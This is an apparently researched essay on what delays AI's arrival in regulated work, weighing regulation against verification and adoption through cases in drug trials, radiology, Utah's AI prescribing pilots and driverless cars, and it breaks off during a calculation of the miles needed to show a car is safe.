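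Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason AI is adopted slowly in high-stakes work. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee how it will behave outside tests. The software company Epic made a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when Epic tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One problem was that the model considered whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the infection first. Narayanan and Kapoor write that limits on the speed of adoption in high-stakes work are "often enforced through regulation", and they expect adoption there to remain slow.

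This differs somewhat from the regulatory-calendar view. If regulation mostly enforces caution that hospitals would need anyway, repealing the rules would speed up adoption less than the length of the approval process suggests. For example, hospitals were already using the sepsis tool, so the obstacle was that the tool wasn't ready, not that they lacked permission to use it.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a much stronger claim in *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* (2023), where he wrote that AI "is already illegal for most of the economy". He started from a chart showing that US prices had fallen in sectors such as consumer electronics and risen sharply in education, health care and housing. He blamed the increases on regulation, professional licensing and monopolies, which he thought had virtually banned new technology from those sectors. As they take up more of the economy,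 he argued, the part that AI can change gets smaller. He concluded that AI couldn't raise overall unemployment, even if it replaced workers wherever the law allowed.

By 2017, Andreessen was already dividing the economy into fast and slow sectors. Fortune (2023) reports that his slow group at the time also included childcare, construction and government. Under this division, AI would reach chips early and medicine late.

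But rising prices are weak evidence that the law is blocking technology, because they can also result from what economists call Baumol's cost disease. Suppose a factory worker and a carer each earn $20 an hour, and the factory worker makes ten items an hour. New machines double the factory worker's output, and wages in both jobs rise to $30 because employers compete for workers. The labour cost of each item falls from $2 to $1.50, but the cost of an hour of care rises from $20 to $30, even though no rule has changed.

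The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a similar objection in Understanding AI. He argues that technologists tend to underestimate the complexity of the physical world, and that this complexity helps explain why computers changed health care, education and housing only modestly. Regulation may well add to the cost of these services, but a price chart can't separate its effect from those of other causes.

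Andreessen's word "illegal" is also too strong. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand AI medical devices. Government is on his slow list too, yet the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. Neither figure shows that prices have fallen or that work has been reorganised, so he could still be right about large economic effects, but both count against the claim that the law keeps AI out.

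### Adoption is slow without regulation too

Regulation does not seem to be the main thing slowing AI's spread, because people make limited use of it even where no regulator stops them. In August 2024, about 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but the Knight First Amendment Institute essay "AI as Normal Technology" cites an estimate that this use came to only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on any given day.

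Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this delay to the time people need to learn new habits and reorganise their work. McKinsey's 2026 survey fits their account, since far more organisations used AI than had redesigned workflows around it. Their theory counts regulation as only one of several delays, so it gives more support to slow roll-out than to the view that regulatory calendars set the order.

Some critics think Narayanan and Kapoor exaggerate how slowly AI will spread. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that AI resembles smartphones and social media, which took off in years instead of decades. It adds that surveys of adults leave out companies' automated use of AI, and that slow adoption is better evidence about institutions than about the technology. But it allows that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about the pace. A forecast of arrival dates has to account for slow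 institutions, whatever they show about the technology.

### Rules can change when people want a product

A forecaster who treats today's rules as permanent will tend to predict that AI will arrive later than it does. The EU has just delayed and simplified its requirements, and in the United States, Utah has begun pilots in which AI prescribes some medicines. Approval can also require less than people assume. Straight Arrow News' *Move fast and heal things?* reports that many AI tools in US health care don't need trials to show that they are accurate or help patients.

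The AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid progress, goes further and suggests that highly advanced AI could help persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. This is speculative and requires such AI to exist first. The group still accepts that industrial uses face more barriers than office work, especially where companies must build robots and refit factories.

Rules also become stricter. The same EU law that postponed the high-risk requirements banned AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. After the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, regulators put new limits on trading. A serious accident with a medical AI or a humanoid could also lead to stricter rules. Forecasting that rules will change is therefore safer than assuming they will always loosen.

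### People use chatbots without waiting

Some of these rules may not apply to a general-purpose chatbot because regulators usually look at what a product is for. A company that sells a program to diagnose skin cancer needs permission to market it as a medical device, but it generally doesn't need that permission to sell a chatbot, even though a doctor can ask the chatbot about a patient's rash.

The AI Futures Project argues that the most cautious institutions are a poor guide to the speed of adoption. A hospital might spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, while its doctors start using a chatbot immediately. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

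Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of this use is mundane. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The gap between 76 and 12 per cent is so large that the two surveys probably measured different things or reached very different groups of doctors. Doctors who ask AI for a second opinion still make the decision themselves. They remain responsible for their patients, and malpractice law and professional codes discourage them from handing over decisions.

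People have also started using AI for legal advice before the law is clear, though a court could still stop them. A reader of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology described a friend who had a chatbot draft a legal document and then paid a lawyer to check it, for a fraction of the cost of a full consultation. The newsletter's reply welcomed this use but warned that lawyers' associations could sue AI companies for practising law without a licence, and might win.

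Most doctors may be using some AI long before any regulator approves an AI doctor. Regulatory permission matters much more if AI's arrival in medicine means treating patients without a doctor's approval than if it means widespread use by doctors.

### When does a rule cause a delay?

A rule delays arrival only if the system would otherwise be ready. In the simple model, where roll-out takes the same time either way:

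**delay caused by permission = permission date − readiness date, or zero if readiness comes later**

If a diagnostic program is good enough in 2027 but can't get permission until 2029, the law delays it by two years. But a long approval process doesn't prove that approval is the obstacle, because the developer may need most of that time to make the product work.

The formula can also understate the effect of a rule. Companies may not invest in a product they have little hope of selling, so a legal ban can be the reason no system is ready. Rules can also shorten roll-out, because hospitals might adopt a tool sooner if an independent body has tested it.

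The best evidence would come from similar places with different rules. Suppose 5 per cent of clinics in each of two neighbouring states use an AI tool. One state then lets the tool work without a doctor's approval, and the other doesn't. Two years later, use has reached 25 per cent in the first state and 20 per cent in the second. The new rule explains about 5 of the first state's 20 percentage points of growth, because use grew by 15 points in the state without it. If use had stayed at 5 per cent in the second state, the rule would probably explain nearly all of the first state's growth.

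Real comparisons are harder to interpret because a state that relaxes its rules may already have more interested clinics or more AI companies, so use might have grown faster there anyway. People can also use a chatbot on either side of a border. Both problems apply to US rules on legal practice, but these rules are still worth studying because they differ between states. Permits for driverless cars also vary by place, and it is easier to see where a car is operating than where someone is asking for legal advice.

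Another possible comparison is between machinery in Northern Ireland and in Great Britain. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly paper, the EU's Machinery Regulation, including the 2026 change on AI, will apply in Northern Ireland, while Great Britain sets its own rules. If AI-controlled machines spread faster in factories in Great Britain than in Northern Ireland after January 2027, the new rules might be one reason. But Northern Ireland is a small market, and manufacturers may build every machine to the stricter standard instead of making two versions, so finding no difference would not prove that the rules had no effect.

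Researchers can also look at what happens right after regulators permit a product. If companies have finished products waiting and sales jump within months, the rule was probably holding them back. But very few American patients were receiving AI eye screening even five years after the FDA authorised it, so by then something other than permission was holding it back.

The AI Act's December 2027 deadline will provide a similar test. If companies release an unusual number of hiring systems in the months before it and very few afterwards, that will be good evidence that the regulatory calendar made AI arrive earlier, at least for those products.

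## Why do different parts of medicine move at different speeds?

A company usually has to test a new drug on hundreds or thousands of patients over many years before selling it. In October 2026, Utah let an AI system start prescribing acne creams on condition that doctors checked its first 100 patients. AI in medicine covers both cases, so a single arrival date for the whole sector would be of little use to a forecaster. It is more useful to look separately at discovering drugs, reading scans and records, and advising or prescribing for patients.

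| Route | Check that matters most | Time for the check | Data available | Permission in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering drugs | Do patients do better than similar patients without the drug? | Years | Plenty on molecules and proteins, little on how people respond to new drugs | FDA approval after trials |
| Reading scans and records | Does the reading match what is really wrong with the patient? | Minutes for a second opinion, up to years for missed disease | Large hospital archives, often with a doctor's report on each scan | Device authorisation, and usually a doctor's signature |
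| Advising or prescribing | Does the patient get better without being harmed? | Minutes for a doctor's opinion, weeks or more for the outcome | Many records of what doctors prescribed, few of what would have worked better | Generally none for a chatbot's advice; a licensed prescriber or a special exemption for prescriptions |

### From candidate to approved drug

Drug researchers first choose a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. They then look for a molecule that acts on it and test the best candidates in cells and animals. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* cites an estimate of 4.5 years for discovery and one more year for these preclinical tests.

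Human trials come next. The average times below are from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, and the success rates are from BIO (2021), the US biotechnology industry's trade association. Both cover 2011 to 2020.

| Stage | What happens | Time | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Researchers test safety and doses, usually on 20 to 100 people | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | They look for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients | 3.6 years | 29% |
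| Phase 3 | They compare it with a placebo or another treatment, usually in 300 to 3,000 patients | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review | The regulator examines the evidence | 1.3 years | 91% |

Multiplying the four rates gives about 8 per cent, so roughly 12 of every 13 drugs that enter human trials fail.

So far, AI has saved time mainly before human trials. Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI, says it found its drug candidates in 12 to 18 months on average, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. Heffernan (2026), in *AI is finding drugs faster*, points out that this comparison is the company's own. Even if AI cut the 5.5 years before human trials to 1.5, a drug would still take 12 years to reach approval, down from 16.

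Finding better drug candidates could matter more than finding them faster, and AI-designed drugs seem to do well in Phase 1. *Redefining drug discovery* cites a 2024 analysis in which 21 of 24 succeeded. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, gives a Phase 1 success rate of 75 per cent for AI-enabled programmes at small companies, well above the rate for similar programmes without AI, but the AI-enabled programmes did no better than the others in Phase 2. Heffernan cites a count of 129 AI-enabled drugs, with success rates of 77.8 per cent in Phase 1 and only 19.5 per cent in Phase 2.

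*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests that AI has helped more in Phase 1 trials than in Phase 2 because Phase 1 success depends mostly on the molecule, and AI is good at designing molecules that behave well in the body. Phase 2 success depends on whether acting on the target helps patients, which AI can't yet predict reliably. Critics cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* argue that the choice of targets may account for some of the Phase 1 success, since most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

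Phase 2 is also where improvement would help most. With the rates in the table, raising Phase 1 success to 80 per cent would lift a drug's overall chance of success from about 8 per cent to 12 per cent. Doubling Phase 2 success to 58 per cent would lift it to about 16 per cent.

### Rentosertib and zasocitinib

Rentosertib is Insilico's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to the company, AI chose the target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a Phase 2a trial in China in which researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, with only about 18 patients in each group. The trial mainly tested safety, and the researchers judged the drug safe and tolerable, with rare side effects including liver problems and diarrhoea.

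The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* reports that this rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on the placebo. The 95 per cent confidence intervals were wide, from 10.9 to 185.9 for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. The difference between the groups was about 119 millilitres, with a rough 95 per cent interval from slightly below zero to about 250. The result is promising but could still be due to chance.

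A Phase 3 trial of rentosertib began in September 2026. According to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), it will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 sites in China, treating each patient for 52 weeks. The main results should come in October 2029. Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to naming a drug candidate, so this trial alone should take about twice as long.

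Zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease plaque psoriasis, is much closer to patients. Its owner, Takeda, tested it in two Phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 patients. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) reports that about 70 per cent of those on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12 per cent on a placebo and 31 per cent on an older pill, apremilast. In another trial, with 604 patients, 36.5 per cent of those on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9 per cent on deucravacitinib, an approved drug with the same target (HealthDay's *EADV*, 2026). The FDA accepted Takeda's application in September 2026 and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

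### Has any AI-designed drug won approval?

By early December 2026, regulators had not approved any drug for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. Two public trackers, *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* (2026) and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), still listed no approved AI-discovered drug in November. But "AI-discovered" has no agreed definition, and IntuitionLabs (2026) notes that FDA records don't show whether a company used AI.

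| Drug | How AI was involved | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib (lung scarring) | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 |
| GB-0895 (severe asthma) | Improved an antibody against a known target | Phase 3 |
| Zasocitinib (psoriasis) | Machine learning and physics simulations helped assess over 13,000 compounds for a known target | FDA review |
| Lirafugratinib (bile-duct cancer) | Discovered on a platform that combines computation, including machine learning, with experiments | Approved 23 September 2026 |

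Relay Therapeutics, which discovered lirafugratinib, calls it the first approved medicine from its platform. Anyone who counts all drugs discovered with substantial help from machine learning could therefore say the first approval has already happened. Under the strictest definition, the leading candidate is rentosertib, which is unlikely to be approved before its main results in late 2029.

The press and developers don't always agree on which drugs to credit to AI. BioSpace ran the headline *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*, but the head of research at Nimbus, the company that discovered the pill, zasocitinib, told PharmaVoice that he wouldn't call it the first AI-approved drug. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and much of the work relied on physics. Roland found that AI programmes most often design a molecule for a known target, and less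 often find the target. A forecast about "AI-discovered drugs" should specify which of these it covers, because the choice can move the date by three years or more.

### The trial is both the check and the legal condition

The same trials show whether a drug works and meet the legal requirement for selling it, so the late arrival of drugs is consistent with both the argument that verification is slow and the view that regulatory timelines cause the delay.

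Dividing up the time helps a little. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) puts the median time for clinical development at 10 years in 2025. Recruitment took a median of more than 16 months, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026). Gaps between trials added 17 months to a typical programme in 2024, as IQVIA's *Global trends in R&D 2025* (2025) reports, and they grew by another three months in 2025. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* gives a median review time of 9.9 months for the most recent period it covers. For a drug that goes through three trials, one after another, this gives roughly:

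| Part of the process | Months |
|---|---|
| Recruiting patients for three trials | 48 |
| Gaps between trials | 20 |
| Official review | 10 |
| Everything else, mainly treating patients and waiting for results | 42 |
| **Total** | **120** |

Adding medians is imprecise, and real trials often overlap. Still, if the review took no time, about 110 of the 120 months would remain. Removing the gaps as well would leave 90. If companies could also recruit every patient instantly, they would still need about three and a half years, much of it spent waiting to see how the drug acts and how the disease develops.

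AI might shorten trial recruitment by finding suitable patients in medical records, but Heffernan reports no noticeable time saving in a randomised test on 355 cancer patients' charts. Research staff took about 37 minutes per chart with or without a language model, though they judged eligibility more accurately with one (76.5 per cent against 71.1).

The law affects how long a drug takes by more than the length of the review, because regulators also decide which trials a company must run. If the law allowed it, some companies would sell drugs after Phase 1, before trials had shown whether they worked. Doctors in the US can prescribe an approved drug for a condition that the FDA hasn't approved it for. In a 2006 study, David Radley and colleagues estimated that this "off-label" use made up 21 per cent of prescriptions for common drugs, and that about three-quarters of it had little or no scientific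 support. So when the law doesn't require a trial, a use can spread well before anyone has tested whether the drug works for it.

Trial length also varies by disease, even under the same law. *Pipeline progress and portfolio management of the top 30 pharma companies* finds that trials lasted 1.1 years on average for drugs for the eyes and ears and 3.9 years for the group that includes cancer drugs. Much of this difference probably comes from how long each disease takes to respond to treatment and how hard it is to find patients, though regulators may also demand more of some drugs than others. Within drug development, at least, the time needed for testing seems to cause much more of the delay than paperwork does.

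### Proxy endpoints

An endpoint is the result that researchers measure in a trial, such as survival. A proxy endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, is a substitute for the result they ultimately care about. Doctors can see within months whether a tumour has shrunk, but may need years to learn whether patients live longer. The FDA approved lirafugratinib because tumours responded in 46 per cent of 116 patients, in a trial with no comparison group.

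The FDA's accelerated approval programme lets companies test drugs for some serious diseases using proxies for patient outcomes. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* reports that drugs approved this way between 2015 and 2022 spent a median of 4.9 years in clinical development, compared with 7.2 years for drugs that used no expedited programme. Some of the difference may be due to the kinds of drug that qualify, but using a proxy that can be measured sooner clearly can save years.

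A proxy can also mislead, because a drug can improve it while harming patients. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign, and in the 1980s doctors used drugs that suppressed them. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial later compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. The record for cancer drugs is better but not reassuring. Ian Liu and colleagues (2024) looked at 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval at least five years earlier, and found that later trials had confirmed a benefit to patients for only 43 per cent of them.

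AI makes a proxy measure, such as a blood marker, more valuable if it reliably predicts whether patients benefit, and more dangerous if it doesn't. A system that designs thousands of molecules to improve the marker may find some that change it without helping the patient.

### Amodei's case for faster medicine

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that highly capable AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years the biological progress that would otherwise take 50 to 100. He accepts that cells and animals grow at their own pace and that trials take time. But he thinks much of biology's progress comes from a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and that many more talented researchers, human or artificial, could make such discoveries far more often.

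His argument about trials is that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit, while an excellent drug proves itself quickly. A standard approximation shows how much this matters:

**patients per group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect size)²**

A drug's effect size is the average improvement divided by the normal variation between patients. A drug with an effect size of 0.25 needs about 256 patients in each of two groups, and one with an effect size of 0.5 needs 64. Suppose a company recruits 40 patients a month and treats each of them for a year. The weaker drug's trial takes about 25 months and the stronger drug's about 15. Doubling the effect cuts the number of patients by three-quarters but the time by only about 40 per cent, because each patient is still treated for a year.

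Amodei also hopes that AI will produce better cell, animal and computer models of disease, so that fewer candidates fail in people. He thinks developing a drug might then take about a year from start to finish, with many in development at once. Earlier work supports the case for better models. In 2016, Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated that a small improvement in how well laboratory tests predict results in patients could be worth more than testing ten times as many molecules.

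Computer models of patients are hard to build. The chemist and Nobel laureate Michael Levitt said at a meeting in Shanghai in 2026 that scientists have good computer models of atoms, electrons and proteins but not of patients. Researchers would have to build patient models from human data, which are slow to collect, and then run trials to test their predictions.

Amodei's main example, the COVID-19 vaccines, was also unusually quick to test. Pfizer's trial had over 40,000 volunteers and needed only 170 infections for its final analysis, and the virus was spreading so fast that these occurred within a few months. A drug to prevent dementia could work just as well, but a trial would still need years to show it. Even very effective drugs must be tested on many people to look for rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about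 1 in 1,000. Takeda's application for zasocitinib includes nearly 3,000 patients, even though the drug's benefit is obvious in far fewer.

Current AI hasn't produced the speed-up. Clinical development took longer in 2025 than in 2024, and Insilico's chief scientist, Ren Feng, says AI-developed drugs haven't shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few have finished late-stage trials. Amodei was writing about much more capable systems, so this doesn't refute him. His argument is strongest for diseases where an excellent drug would show results within weeks, and weakest for slow diseases without a trustworthy proxy for the eventual outcome.

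### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would be better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, and ten years have now passed.

Radiology looked ideal for AI because hospitals had stored millions of scans, many with a written report, and a second radiologist could check a reading in minutes. In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health released more than 100,000 chest X-rays. Stanford researchers trained a program called CheXNet on them and reported that it detected pneumonia better than the average of four radiologists.

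Programs that were accurate on one collection of images weren't always as accurate on images from other hospitals. John Zech and colleagues (2018) found that a similar program did worse on X-rays from new hospitals in three of five comparisons. It had also learned to tell which hospital an X-ray came from, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was much more common at some hospitals than others.

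Later evidence is stronger, especially for breast cancer. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI first rated each scan's risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. With AI, doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary screening, and did 44 per cent fewer readings.

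Finding more cancers doesn't prove the method is better, because some of them might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which took about two more years. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which is good evidence that the AI-supported method didn't miss more of the dangerous cancers than the old one.

Regulators have already authorised many medical AI devices. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* counted 1,614 with FDA authorisation by November 2026, most of them for radiology. The count is unofficial but consistent with Lee and Youn's earlier one. Few of these devices are allowed to work without a radiologist. One exception in the EU is software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, which has been certified since 2022 to report on chest X-rays by itself when it finds nothing abnormal.

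Demand for radiologists grew anyway. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in 2025 that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000, about 48 per cent more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the New York Times that he had been talking only about reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

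One reason is that radiologists do much more than read scans. Mousa cites a study in which reading took up only 36 per cent of their time, and the rest went to tasks such as advising other doctors and supervising scans. If AI halved the reading time, it would save 18 per cent of their time, and 22 per cent more patients would use up the saving. Doctors have also kept ordering more scans as populations age and scanning gets faster.

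Hinton's forecast was therefore wrong mostly because it treated doing one of a radiologist's tasks as doing the whole job. AI had matched specialists at reading some kinds of scans within about five years. Data, quick second opinions and FDA authorisation were all available, so a lack of any of them doesn't explain the growth in radiology jobs well. Radiologists' mix of tasks, the legal need for their signature and the slow roll-out of AI explain it better.

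### Utah grants permission in steps

People can ask chatbots for medical advice without waiting for a regulator, but the advice isn't always reliable in practice. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 people in Britain written medical scenarios. Chatbots working alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but people who used the same chatbots did so in less than 35 per cent, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Users often left out important details or ignored good suggestions. The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting the necessary details from users.

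Prescribing normally requires a licence, but Utah has waived this rule for a few companies. Its first pilot, with Doctronic, lets AI renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 190 common medicines, excludes pain and ADHD drugs, and requires doctors to review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine before the AI can renew drugs in that class without a doctor's review.

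TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) summarises the first five months of results, which Utah published. In every 1,000 cases, the AI recommended about 720 renewals and passed the other 280 to a doctor. Doctors agreed with about 655 of the renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65. They thought the AI had been too cautious in about 87 of the cases it passed on.

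These figures measure agreement with doctors and don't show whether patients stayed healthy. The doctors also based their judgement on information the AI had gathered, so they might not have noticed a question it failed to ask. Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, complaining that nobody had told it about the agreement beforehand. Utah kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list.

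The second company, Nolla Health, met the board first. Since 5 October 2026 its AI has been able to issue new prescriptions for eight acne treatments that patients put on their skin. The patient scans their face with an app and enters their medical history, and the AI chooses a treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes how the doctors' role shrinks:

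| Patients | What a doctor reviews |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, once a week, after it has gone out |
| After that | At least 10 per cent of prescriptions, once a month |

With a new drug, the regulator normally waits for the trials and then makes one main decision. Utah instead allows limited use first and gives the AI more freedom as evidence comes in. This doesn't fit the simple model of arrival, which has one date for permission and another for readiness. A forecaster could reasonably choose as the arrival date the first prescription, the first one that no doctor checked beforehand, or the end of the pilot, which lasts a year and could run for two more. Utah's AI office says that taking part doesn't mean the state has approved or endorsed a product, according to The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*.

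The steps guard against some mistakes better than others. If 2,000 patients a month used Nolla and 1 per cent got the wrong treatment, doctors checking a tenth of the prescriptions would see about 2 of the 20 mistakes each month, enough to notice a pattern before long. But if 500 patients had no serious reactions, that would only show that the rate is probably below about 1 in 170. That may be good enough for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but not for a blood thinner, because one wrong dose can cause a fatal bleed before a doctor reviews the prescription a month later.

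## What do driverless cars show about the rival explanations?

Driverless cars are the longest-running case of AI entering work that is both physical and regulated. They have spread in steps, like Utah's prescribing systems, but over decades instead of months, so forecasters can compare each explanation with what happened.

### From Munich to fourteen cities

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1987 | The engineer Ernst Dickmanns has a car that drives itself on a motorway near Munich |
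| 2007 | Several cars finish the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US military contest on mock city streets |
| 2009 | Google starts the project that becomes Waymo |
| 2020 | Waymo opens a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix |
| 2022–2023 | Waymo expands to San Francisco and Los Angeles. Cruise, a General Motors company, also runs driverless taxis in San Francisco and, from December 2022, in Austin |
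| October 2023 | A Cruise taxi drags a pedestrian whom another car has just hit. General Motors suspends the service and closes it for good in December 2024 |
| 2025 | Waymo adds Austin and Atlanta |
| 2026 | Waymo adds nine more cities |

The industry expected to move much faster. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, tracks twenty forecasts that executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and in his judgement none had come true. His standard is strict, since he counts a taxi that relies on remote helpers as only partly driverless.

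Waymo's service reached 14 cities in September 2026, when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). By the end of June, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. There were 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, 50 per cent more than a year earlier, according to state figures (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

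Waymo doesn't say how many cars it has in each city. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reports Bloomberg estimates that total more than 3,600 cars, including over 1,200 in San Francisco. Brooks's figure of about 4,000 licensed vehicles in San Francisco therefore looks closer to the whole US fleet. An August 2025 estimate was about 1,800 cars in five cities, so the fleet has roughly doubled in a year.

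Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. All the driverless miles Waymo had recorded by June 2026 add up to less than 0.01 per cent of that. Whether driverless cars have arrived depends on the standard. They offer a service to the public in ten US cities, but they are far from accounting for one per cent of US driving.

### Carmakers had plenty of data early

In 2016 Tesla said that its customers' cars had sent it data from 780 million miles of driving. Waymo had driven only about 20 million miles on public roads by early 2020, the year it opened its service in Phoenix. If the amount of data determined which company came first, Tesla should have been first by several years. It started carrying passengers in Austin in 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla's taxis still had a human driver inside or in a car close behind.

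This comparison isn't an entirely fair test of the data-supply view. Tesla's early records were much less detailed than Waymo's, which came from cars with laser sensors and radar as well as cameras, so Waymo may have had more usable data. Better data also helped the whole industry in the 2010s, when large collections of labelled images made it possible to train software that recognises pedestrians and other cars.

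But even a huge record of ordinary driving contains few examples of the most dangerous situations. At the US death rate, 780 million miles of human driving would include only eight or nine deaths, each in different circumstances. Many unusual situations are less serious but just as hard to prepare for. In November 2025, outside Brooks's house, an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out of the back. Brooks had to walk towards the car three times to make it back up. He thinks a remote worker eventually told it to turn round, which a human driver would have done at once.

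### Early permission didn't bring early service

US states set most of the rules on whether a car needs a human driver, and they did so at very different times.

| State | When it explicitly allowed cars with no human driver | First public driverless service |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2017 | Austin, December 2022 |
| Arizona | 2018 | Phoenix, 2020 |
| Florida | 2019 | Miami, 2026 |
| California | 2018 for tests, 2022 for paid rides | San Francisco, 2022 |

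Texas was the first of the four to allow driverless cars, but Cruise didn't start a service in Austin until about five years later. California had the most demanding permits, yet its residents could ride in a driverless taxi months before people in Texas and years before people in Florida. Texas law can't explain why Tesla put an employee in its Austin taxis either, since other companies could already operate there without one.

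A company can launch in only a few places at a time, so these dates don't rule out an effect from the law. Arizona's relaxed attitude was probably one reason Waymo chose Phoenix, along with the city's wide roads and dry weather. Permission seems to have influenced where the first services opened more than when the technology was ready for them.

Other countries fit this pattern. Germany passed a law in 2021 that allows driverless cars in approved areas, but in 2026 Waymo was still preparing to launch in Munich, almost forty years after Dickmanns's demonstration. In China, the technology company Baidu received permits for paid driverless rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022, and by October 2025 it was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week. Baidu was ready to use its permits when it got them, so the date of regulatory approval mattered much more in China than in Germany.

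California offers a more precise test. In mid-August 2026 its regulator approved Waymo's expansion across 18 counties, including San Diego, and the San Diego service opened about two weeks later. Waymo was clearly waiting for the approval, but it had prepared San Diego alongside Denver and Tampa and opened all three together. The wait therefore probably delayed San Diego by a few weeks at most.

Regulators can also withdraw permission. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the accident in October 2023, and the company never carried passengers without a driver again. The suspension did far more to end the service than any lack of data, though it came about because the car had failed and Cruise had not been open about it.

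### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Fatal crashes are so rare that a company needs a long time to find out whether its cars cause fewer of them. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how long that would take.

US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If driverless cars have exactly the same rate, the chance of getting through any one mile without a death is 0.9999999891. The chance of getting through *n* miles is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than the human one, a company has to drive so far without a death that a car with the human rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of doing the same:

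**n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles**

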